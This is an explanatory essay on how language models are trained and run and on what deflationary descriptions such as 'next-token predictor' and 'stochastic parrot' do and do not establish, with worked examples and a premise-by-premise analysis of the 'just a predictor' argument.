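# "Just Next-Token Prediction": Deflationary Descriptions of Language Models and What Follows from Them

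## How language models are trained and used

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights) that developers have trained on text so that it can continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Critics often describe them as "just next-token predictors" and draw conclusions from this about what the systems can do, whether they understand anything, and whether anyone should worry about them. The phrase has an exact technical origin in the first stage of training, but people also use it to make different claims about what a finished model outputs and what happens inside it.

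### Tokens and the pretraining loss

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities add up to one and are called the model's distribution over the next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be".

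Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can add information from "class" to the list for "it". After the last layer, the network converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

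In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and score its distribution at every position against the token that actually came next. The score is the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over the text. (Technical papers call it cross-entropy.) For a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

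Take the four-word text "The kettle boiled over", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled | over | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 12.21, so the average is 3.05. More than half of the total comes from "kettle", which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss at that position would have been 0, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. An optimisation algorithm then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly. If the shift raised the probability of "over" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss at that position would fall to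 0.69 and the average to 2.88. The average over a large body of text never reaches zero, because most sentences could have continued in more than one way.

The formula depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, not on how it computes them. Any computation that puts more probability on the correct token scores better, whether it amounts to looking up word pairs in a table or to something like arithmetic.

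A single text changes the weights very little. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted documents picked by coin flip from closely matched pairs. One pass over a document raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token relative to its held-out partner, which makes each token about 2 percent more probable on average. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of repetitions. These results cover only one model at one stage of training, but they give an idea of how small the effect of a single text is. Developers compensate by training on a very large amount of text. Olmo 3, a later model family also from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, according to Ettinger,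 Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*.

### Generating text

When training ends, the developers freeze the weights. To produce text, a program gives the model some opening text (the prompt), and the model returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

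A setting outside the model determines how the program picks a token. The program can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. Before a random draw, a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution that a model has learned from the samples that users see. Lin attributes much of the familiar cautious "assistant voice" to low temperatures and to long instructions that the product adds to the prompt.

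Generation also differs from training in its input. During pretraining, the input at every position is the true preceding text, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the training text is "The kettle boiled", but after "The kettle" the model gives "whistled" most of the probability. The model incurs the loss for "boiled", and its input at the next position is still "The kettle boiled". During generation there is no true text, so the input includes the tokens already generated. If the program draws "whistled", the model next predicts what follows "The kettle whistled". A wrong digit or a misspelt name also stays in the input for every later token. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) use the standard terms "teacher forcing" for training on the true text and "autoregressive inference" for generation from the model's own output. They object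 that arguments about next-token prediction often conflate the two, although each can fail in its own way.

In both cases, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For the kettle sentence this is 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.20 × 0.25, or five in a million. Changing the next-token probabilities therefore changes how likely the model is to produce one complete answer rather than another, and much of post-training works on complete answers.

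### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do anything else. For a column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, but much larger base models also ramble. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints a comparison of two models given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and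 stops.

In a conversation with a chatbot, the model is still continuing a text. The software joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each party's turn begins, and the model continues the sequence from the marker for the assistant's turn. Post-training changes which continuations are probable at that point.

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with answers they consider good and train the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining, though often computed only on the answer's tokens. This is still next-token prediction in the full technical sense, on different text.

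Learning from preferences works on whole answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. A common formula turns a pair of scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}.$$

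Scores of 2 and 1 would thus mean a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert contrasts this with imitation, which updates the model token by token towards one prescribed text, whereas here the training signal applies to the whole response and includes answers to avoid. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising it too hard makes the model worse, so developers add terms that restrain the optimisation.

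Developers can also build preference data without asking people to compare answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled 200,000 prompts and took the preferred answer to each from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answer from a model with 0.6 billion. They then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Training on the contrast between the two answers improved their model, even though further imitation of the larger model's answers had made it worse.

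Where a program can check the answer, developers can reward success itself. The objective is then the expected reward of a whole response:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ runs over all possible responses, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a response under the weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $J$ is the chance that a sampled response is right. For Olmo 3, the checking program compares the model's answer with a reference answer in mathematics, runs test cases in programming, and tests whether the response meets the prompt's constraints in instruction following. The same training run also included open-ended chat, where no such check exists, so another language model gives the response a score between 0 and 1.

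One training step works roughly as follows. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt, say eight, and each earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. Every token in a response gets the same credit, including tokens that didn't contribute to the result. When all eight responses earn the same reward, the differences are zero, and the Olmo 3 team drops the group.

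This objective gives a solution full reward if it passes the check and none if it fails, however plausible it looks. The solution doesn't have to match any existing text, so a model can be rewarded for one that nobody has written before.

Current recipes combine these methods, and no slogan describes the result well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate expert models for domains such as mathematics and coding, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The developers then combine the experts into a single student model by on-policy distillation. The student writes responses, and training moves its next-token distribution closer to the experts' distributions for the same text. The target is again a distribution over next tokens, but it comes from models trained with reinforcement learning,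 and the preceding text is the student's own output rather than a document from the web.

Base-model training and post-training are not sharply separated. The Olmo 3 team put instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of base-model training. Base-model training still took much longer, at about 47 days for the 32-billion-weight model compared with about 9 for post-training. These times do not measure how much each stage contributes to the model's behaviour, and there is still disagreement about how far post-training changes what the model is.

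### Written-out reasoning and tools

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps are ordinary tokens that the program samples one at a time and adds to the input, so every later step can use the results already written. To multiply 37 by 24, a model can write that 37 × 20 is 740 and that 37 × 4 is 148, and then add the two. It can also write that an earlier line was wrong and try another approach. The faulty line stays in the input, but later tokens need not build on it. Where the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours steps that tend to lead to right answers. It does not directly require the steps to resemble a person's working or to describe the computation inside the network.

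When a model has tools, its input can also include results from outside the model. Developers train or instruct the model to write certain strings as requests, such as to run a command, search a database or open a file. Ordinary software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. In The Argument, Piper describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she typed that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. The system found the file, read the message, identified the fault and repaired the code, and the game then worked. The model produced only tokens throughout, and the surrounding software turned some of them into actions and returned the results.

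Lin concludes that a claim about capability should name the whole system, including its tools and sampling settings. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Because that range covers several models, the gap does not show exactly how much the tools added. But it is large enough that a model's score without tools is a poor guide to the score of a system built around it.

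### What "next-token predictor" can mean

As a description of the training objective, "just next-token prediction" means that developers trained the model to predict the next token. This is true of pretraining and imitation, but it describes only part of the training for a chatbot that has also gone through preference learning or reinforcement learning.

The output reading of the phrase is that the model emits a probability distribution over the next token. This remains true after further training. Banaei and colleagues put their OLMo 2 models through the full official post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, and could still read a log-probability for every token of a document. The output reading does not apply to models built differently, such as diffusion language models, which do not write token by token from left to right.

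The mechanism reading is the most ambitious. On this reading, the model works internally only from surface statistics about which words tend to follow which, without using any representation of grammar or subject matter. Tyler Austin Harper leans toward this view in an Atlantic article that Piper criticizes. He writes that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses", which denies one kind of internal process and asserts another.

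People arguing about the phrase switch between these readings without noticing. Piper holds that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors, because their developers trained them further. A reader commented on the column that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors" and that fine-tuning shifts the distribution. Both are right, since Piper meant the training objective and the reader meant the output. But the reader also said Harper was correct, and Harper's claim was about the process inside the model, which the form of the output does not reveal. Even Lin, whose article warns against reading too much into the phrase, says that models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level" but describes only what they output and how developers train them.

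Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, uses a comparison with evolution to distinguish a model's training objective from the mechanism it learns. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. The comparison shows that we cannot infer the mechanism from the objective. Identifying the mechanism requires evidence from inside trained models.

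A system's capability is what it can reliably do. This is a separate question because different mechanisms can produce the same result on a given task. The table lists what would establish each claim for a chatbot in current use.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Objective: developers trained it to predict the next token | Records of the loss or reward at every training stage; if any stage used another objective, the claim is only partly true |
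| Output: it emits a distribution over the next token | The model's code, or log-probabilities read at each position |
| Mechanism: it works by surface word statistics alone | Tests on novel text that such statistics suffice to explain, together with internal experiments in which no representation of grammar or subject matter affects the output |
| Capability: it can reliably do a given task | Repeated tests on new and varied items, with the model, tools and settings specified |

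Anyone can check the objective and output claims for Olmo 3, because its developers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. For closed commercial models, outsiders depend on what the companies disclose. The mechanism claim is harder to test even with full access. Millière and Buckner point out that decoding information from a network's internal activity shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model relies on it, researchers have to alter or erase it and see whether the output changes. Capability tests are also hard to interpret, because a model can pass when the test items were in its training data and can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

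## What "autocomplete", "statistics" and "stochastic parrot" each claim

People who call a language model a next-token predictor often treat that description as interchangeable with others, such as autocomplete, statistics, pattern matching, matrix multiplication, a lookup table, a blurry JPEG, or a stochastic parrot. These are different claims, and a system can fit one without fitting the rest. For example, a weather model makes predictions, but it doesn't imitate anyone the way a parrot does.

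### Seven descriptions

| Description | Literal meaning | Reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The system continues text that someone has begun | Output |
| Just statistics | Developers fitted the system to data; more narrowly, it works from counts of which words occur together | Objective in the broad sense, mechanism in the narrow one |
| Pattern matching | The program compares the input with stored templates and applies the rule that belongs to the one that fits | Mechanism |
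| Matrix multiplication | The hardware multiplies grids of numbers | Mechanism, but only at the level of arithmetic |
| Lookup table | The system stores an answer for every input and retrieves it | Mechanism |
| Blurry JPEG | The weights hold a compressed copy of the training text, with detail missing | Mechanism |
| Stochastic parrot | The system repeats pieces of text in random combinations, without understanding them | Mechanism, together with a claim about meaning |

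Autocomplete is a product feature that programs can provide in different ways. A search box can rank queries that other people have typed, and a phone keyboard can run a small neural network. The word also suggests low capability, because the suggestions on a phone are short and often silly. But a system that continued the statement of a theorem with a correct proof would also be completing text.

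"Statistics" has a broad and a narrow sense. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes statistical approaches as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use them to produce outputs for new inputs. This description fits every language model, as well as programs that calculate the likely shape of a protein. People who say "just statistics" usually mean, more narrowly, that the model works from counts of which words appear near which. Bender describes language models as "modeling the distribution of word forms in text", which is a fair account of what training aims at but doesn't explain how the network arrives at its probabilities.

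"Pattern matching" has an exact sense in programming, and the chatbot ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, is a good example. Bender describes one rule that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase, and another that looked for the word "everybody" and could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum wrote the rules himself, so ELIZA matched patterns without statistics or prediction. In looser use, "pattern matching" means responding to any regularity, including when a doctor recognises measles by the rash, and the term no longer implies a limit.

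"Matrix multiplication" describes the model's arithmetic. The headline of El País' interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), with Bender and the sociologist Hanna, makes the similar point that people imagine a mind behind a text that an AI wrote, but there are only numbers. The description is not quite right if taken literally, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. A network that did nothing else could replace all its layers with a single one. Transformers apply other functions between the multiplications, and the depth of the network matters only because of them. The larger problem is that the same arithmetic can run an image classifier, a chess program or a table of word counts. Someone has to study a particular set of weights to find out which of these it resembles.

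In a February 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from an image, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with plausible values. On Chiang's comparison, the model's weights store the text of the web with a similar loss of detail, and its invented facts correspond to the smudges in the picture. The New Republic's podcast *The Great A.I. Hallucination* describes a case that fits this well. Asked for lawyers who had sexually harassed someone, ChatGPT named a prominent lawyer and cited a Washington Post story about the incident. The lawyer and the newspaper were real, but ChatGPT had invented the incident and the story.

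But good compression can involve more than blurring. Chiang points out that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would probably be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He took the errors of GPT-3, a model from 2020, as evidence that it had not derived those rules. Describing a later model as compression does not tell us whether it has.

News coverage often conflates "stochastic parrot" with next-token prediction. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) explains the phrase as meaning that a chatbot has learned to repeat the most probable thing in each conversation without understanding any of it. But repeating and predicting are different activities, and "the most probable thing" leaves out the meaning of "stochastic", since a program that always chose the most probable token would involve no chance.

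### Lovelace, Turing and Weizenbaum

Arguments of this kind are older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In a passage that Bender quotes, she says that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing discussed this objection in 1950, in the same paper that proposed the imitation game, where an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages. He replied that machines often surprised him, and then considered machines that learn. For language models, the point about learning matters more than the one about surprise. Lovelace's remark suits a program whose every step someone wrote in advance, but training sets a language model's weights, so nobody orders the individual steps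 by which it answers a question, and often nobody knows them.

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper on ELIZA by observing that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, its magic crumbles away, and the observer moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curiosities. The move was fair for ELIZA, since its rules accounted for every reply it gave. The plain explanation of a language model usually covers the training objective and the loop that picks tokens. It may have the same effect on the listener, but it leaves out what the weights compute, which is the part that corresponds to ELIZA's rules.

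Deflationary words can also be useful because they avoid claims that nobody has supported. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recall a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. Renaming the loop removes the unsupported claim but does not show that it is false, which McDermott left to be argued on the evidence. Calling the loop "just a G0034" would also beg the question, because it assumes that the loop implements no part of understanding.

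### The paper of 2021

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team, and Google objected to the paper before publication. Gebru left in December 2020 (she says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation), and Google fired Mitchell a few months later. The dispute helped make the paper famous.

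"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about social and environmental harm. It cites an estimate that training one transformer, together with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It argues that text from the web overrepresents the views of people who already hold power, and that developers collect more of it than they can document. It also describes models that produce abuse, help extremists recruit, or reveal personal information from their training data. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Many of these harms do not depend on whether a model understands anything, because a model that did would still use electricity and could still reveal someone's phone number.

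The definition comes late in the paper, in a section on why people mistake a model's output for meaningful text. It combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that nothing in the model's text comes from an intention to communicate. Bender and colleagues give as their reason that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot do it. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, considers the objection that the web is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, and answers that the text preserves the form of this sharing but not the intent behind it. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. By this test, the answer could change without any change to the model, for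 example if an airline promised to honour every fare its chatbot quotes. The claim about intent is therefore partly about social arrangements, and experiments on the network alone could not settle it.

In the same sentence, Bender and her co-authors deny that the text is grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. If this means that the network contains no representation of such things, it is a claim about mechanism, and researchers can test it by looking for the representations and interfering with them. The absence of a listener from the training data has little bearing on this claim, because a network could learn to keep track of the board from written records of chess games, whether or not the players meant to communicate anything. The paper's other reason for the denial is that the training data contain only linguistic form and no meaning. Bender and Alexander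 Koller had argued for this a year earlier, with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable.

Salvaggio takes "grounded" to require more than an internal representation. He says a chatbot that looks up a live train timetable still only receives more text, so little has changed at the level of meaning. On that reading, finding a representation of a chessboard inside a network would not refute the paper's claim. He finds it harder to accept the denial that the text is grounded in a model of the reader's mind, because an industry now adjusts these systems to an imagined reader, for example through training on human preferences.

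Bender and colleagues also make a psychological claim, that readers supply the coherence they find in a text. When people communicate, they normally share some common ground and form a picture of each other's intentions, and readers form such a picture even of a writer they have never met. The paper gives an example in which GPT-3 continued a question about a Russian mercenary group with more questions and answers, including a detailed life of the group's leader. A reader naturally imagines an informed author. They are surely right about this habit, which ELIZA's users showed with far less to go on. But if people read intentions into text wherever it comes from, their impression is weak evidence either way, and neither it nor the habit can show whether a model has a representation of its subject.

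"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, using information about how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". How much this claims depends on the length of the sequences, which the paper does not specify. If they can be single words, the description excludes almost nothing, because nearly every English sentence, including those people write, recombines observed forms. If they must be several words long, the description excludes more and can be tested by checking how much of a model's output occurs word for word in its training data, and whether the rest consists of short borrowed stretches joined end to end.

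### What the authors say they meant

Bender explained the metaphor herself in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the edited text of an interview from October 2024. She said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat back without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. When an interviewer objected that chatbots produce new text, she answered that the word "stochastic" covers this, because the system parrots things back with randomness that follows a probability distribution, so the result is not verbatim.

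She also explains that the parrot phrase was about running a language model by itself to generate text, which was still rare enough in late 2020 that the authors felt they were on "thin ice" in discussing it. Most language models then worked as components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, the information came from the person speaking, one program proposed several word sequences that could match the sound, and the language model ranked them by how much they resembled ordinary text.

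By 2023 the phrase was so common that the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had already tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender objects that calling people stochastic parrots belittles them to make the machines look better. She regards the phrase as a plain description of a language model and an insult only when applied to a person. The phrase means, among other things, that the model has no inner life, which is a much larger claim than one about how text combines. In a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Bender repeated that she had not meant it as an insult. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she added that the phrase was never a label for all AI and applies only to large language models that generate synthetic text.

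Mitchell published her own clarification in March 2026, in a post whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. She applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. In her account, a language model parrots small spans of its training text, chosen because they are probable continuations, but is not designed to play back the text as a whole. She also defends the phrase as a way to discourage people from inferring a humanlike process from humanlike output.

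These clarifications make the phrase more accurate but also weaker. The smaller the spans, the closer the claim comes to saying that a model writes with words it has seen before. It is also unclear whether Bender and Mitchell apply the phrase to the same systems. In the 2024 interview, Bender calls the AI summaries above Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", although they are part of a larger product. Someone who dismisses a coding system with tools as a stochastic parrot may be able to cite Bender in support, but can hardly cite Mitchell.

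Other people have used the phrase much more broadly. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the journalist Jesse Singal quotes the researcher David Manheim's complaint that people keep repeating the phrase without specifying what the argument is. Manheim wrote a paper to separate the possible arguments and say which are valid.

### A text generator that fits the descriptions

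The deflationary descriptions are accurate for a program that imitates English based on how often one word follows another. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced text this way in 1948. The program is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state is a single word, and the program learns only from pairs of adjacent words.

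Suppose its entire training text is "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the mouse. The mouse ate the cheese." If we ignore capital letters and treat the full stop as a word, counting the pairs gives this table:

| Current word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| the | cat 1/3, mouse 1/3, dog 1/6, cheese 1/6 |
| dog | chased 1 |
| cat | chased 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
| mouse | ate 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
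| chased | the 1 |
| ate | the 1 |
| cheese | full stop 1 |
| full stop | the 1 |

To write a sentence, the program starts from "the", draws the next word from that row, moves to the row for the word it drew, and continues until it draws a full stop. One possible result is "The dog chased the cheese". Its probability is one in 36, because "dog" and "cheese" each have a 1/6 chance of being drawn after "the" and the other steps are certain. This sentence is not in the training text, so even a program this simple can write something new. It can also write "The cat chased the mouse ate the cheese", because when it draws the word after "mouse" it has no record that the mouse was being chased.

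All seven descriptions fit the program. It completes text from statistics, which it keeps in a lookup table, and it matches the current word against the rows. The table is also a matrix, and multiplying it by itself gives the probabilities two words ahead (a full stop comes two words after "the" half the time). The table is a blurry copy of its source, since the text "The dog chased the mouse. The cat chased the cat. The mouse ate the cheese" produces the same table, so the program has lost track of who chased whom. The program also fits the definition of a stochastic parrot exactly. Every pair of adjacent words in its output occurs in the training text, and anyone can read the eight rows and confirm that they contain no representation of animals or of a reader.

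This program also has the same training objective as a large language model. Setting each probability to the observed frequency gives the lowest average loss possible on this text for a program that sees only the current word. Its output has the same form too. Bender and colleagues define language models by their training task, which they trace back to Shannon, so their definition covers both this program and GPT-3. They note that models of Shannon's type usually work from at most five words at a time, whereas transformers use much longer stretches of text. The definition does not specify what a transformer does with those stretches. We know that the eight-row program stitches words together because we can see its table, not because of what it was built to predict.

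Some people call language models Markov chains. This is mathematically true of any model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens, if the current state is all the text the model can read. But there are then too many states for anyone to write out the table of transition probabilities.

### Why a large model cannot be a table

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A table for pairs needs 50,000 rows, one for each current token, and 2.5 billion entries, which is feasible. A table that takes account of the last 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, needs a row for every possible sequence of that length:

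$$50{,}000^{20} = (5 \times 10^4)^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}.$$

That is about $10^{94}$ contexts. GPT-3 has far fewer weights than that, 175 billion or $1.75 \times 10^{11}$. The training text is also far too small to contain them all. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens contain at most 5.9 trillion different 20-token sequences, about one in $10^{81}$ of those possible. Current models read many thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible contexts far larger still.

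Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that no user will ever type. But even if only 10 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ sensible contexts, about 17 million times as many as the training text could contain. For most contexts of any appreciable length, a model therefore has no stored row to use. It must generalise from its training text to produce a distribution for text that was not in it.

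The calculation does not rule out a model storing some passages. Famous quotations occur many times in the training text, and Bender and colleagues cite researchers who extracted personal information from a language model and found larger models more susceptible. A model that can recite a poem from memory may still have to compute its answer to a new question.

The calculation also doesn't show how a model generalises. Even word-count models generalise crudely. If a sequence of five words never appeared in its training text, such a model can drop the earliest word and use the counts for the last four, then for the last three, and so on. This handles any input but ignores most of it. A better method might treat similar words alike, so that what the model learned about "kettle" also helps with "saucepan". Or a model might represent the situation the text describes and update that representation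 as the text goes on.

These methods can give the same answer. Take the text "Marta put the keys in the blue tin and the coins in the red tin. Then she swapped the contents. The keys are now in the". The right continuation is "red". A model that tracked the contents of the tins would give it, but so would one that repeated the last colour mentioned. If the final sentence is about the coins, the right answer is "blue" and repeating the last colour fails. A model could still get both right by naming whichever colour did not appear next to the object, but that shortcut fails if Marta swaps the contents twice. Enough variations like these can rule out particular shortcuts, but there may always be another that nobody has thought of. This is one reason researchers also examine the computation inside the network.

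## The argument from "just a predictor", premise by premise

People seldom write out the step from "it just predicts the next token" to "so it can't reason". In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The model is a next-token predictor.
2. Next-token predictors only associate words with other words.
3. Ability Y takes more than associating words.
4. So the model lacks Y.

Y can be any disputed capacity, such as reasoning, planning or understanding. The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "next-token predictor" means the same thing in the first two. Each of those two premises is true on some reading of the phrase, but showing that both are true on the same reading would take further evidence.

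### Running the argument on each reading

On the objective reading, premise 1 means developers trained the model to predict the next token. This is true of a base model and partly true of a chatbot. Premise 2 means any system trained this way only associates words. The training formula doesn't support that, because two networks that give the same probability to "888" after "37 × 24 =" get the same loss there, even if one of them multiplies and the other has memorised the line.

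On the output reading, premise 1 is true of nearly every current chatbot, but premise 2 is false as a general claim. Suppose a physicist sits in a room with a screen that shows some text. She has to give a probability for each token that could come next. A program then picks tokens from her distributions, as it would from a model's, until the answer is complete. The text begins "A stone falls from rest from a height of 20 metres. If g is 10 metres per second squared, the number of seconds until it lands is". She calculates

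$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20}{10}} = 2$$

and puts 0.97 on "2". If the height were 45 metres, she would put it on "3". This is a slow way to consult a physicist, but she emits a distribution over the next token and she is using physics to do it.

We can also make her fit much of the objective reading. Suppose her employer cuts her pay at each position by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave the correct token, and she practises on old texts until the cuts stop shrinking. Her incentive now matches the one in the pretraining loss, and she still does physics because that is the best way to keep her pay.

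A critic can fairly object that the physicist learned her physics somewhere else, and that premise 2 was never about people. The example refutes only the claim that anything with this output, or this incentive, must be associating words. It doesn't show that language models resemble her. The critic could restrict premise 2 to neural networks that start from random weights and learn from text alone. That is a reasonable claim, but it is a generalisation about a class of trained networks, so testing it requires examining some of them.

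On the mechanism reading, premise 2 is true by definition, because "next-token predictor" here means a system that works by surface word statistics alone. But premise 1 is then the claim the two sides disagree about, and neither the training records nor the form of the output can establish it.

| Meaning of "next-token predictor" | Premise 1: the model is one | Premise 2: such systems only associate words |
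|---|---|---|
| Developers trained it to predict the next token | True of base models, partly true of chatbots | Does not follow from the training formula |
| It emits a distribution over the next token | True | False in general (the physicist) |
| It works by surface word statistics alone | Needs evidence from inside the model | True by definition |

The argument persuades people because premise 1 sounds like an engineering fact and premise 2 sounds like a definition. Both impressions are correct, but on different readings, so the argument equivocates.

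The argument works for some systems. One is a word-pair program like the one with eight rows, but trained on more text, where Y is the ability to name the capitals of both France and Peru. The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is" end in the same word, so the program must use the same row of its table for both. If that row gives probability $p$ to "Paris" and $q$ to "Lima", then $p + q$ is at most 1, so the program's average chance of answering correctly is at most one half. Anyone can check premise 1 by reading the program, and the calculation proves the rest. Nobody has a comparable proof that limits how well a large language model can answer questions of this kind.

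Premise 3 also needs checking for each Y. Even the eight-row program could write a new sentence, so writing one requires only word associations. People who substitute "creativity" or "reasoning" for Y often don't specify which tasks they mean, and some of those tasks may require very little.

### Nothing-buttery, justaism and the redescription fallacy

This pattern of argument is older than language models. People usually credit the word "nothing-buttery" to Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain. It refers to the idea that describing something in terms of its parts shows that it is nothing but those parts. MacKay objected to the words "nothing but", not to mechanical descriptions themselves. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), written for a journal about Christianity and modern research, sets out to explain how scientists can study the brain and nervous system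 in the same way as the heart, lungs or kidneys.

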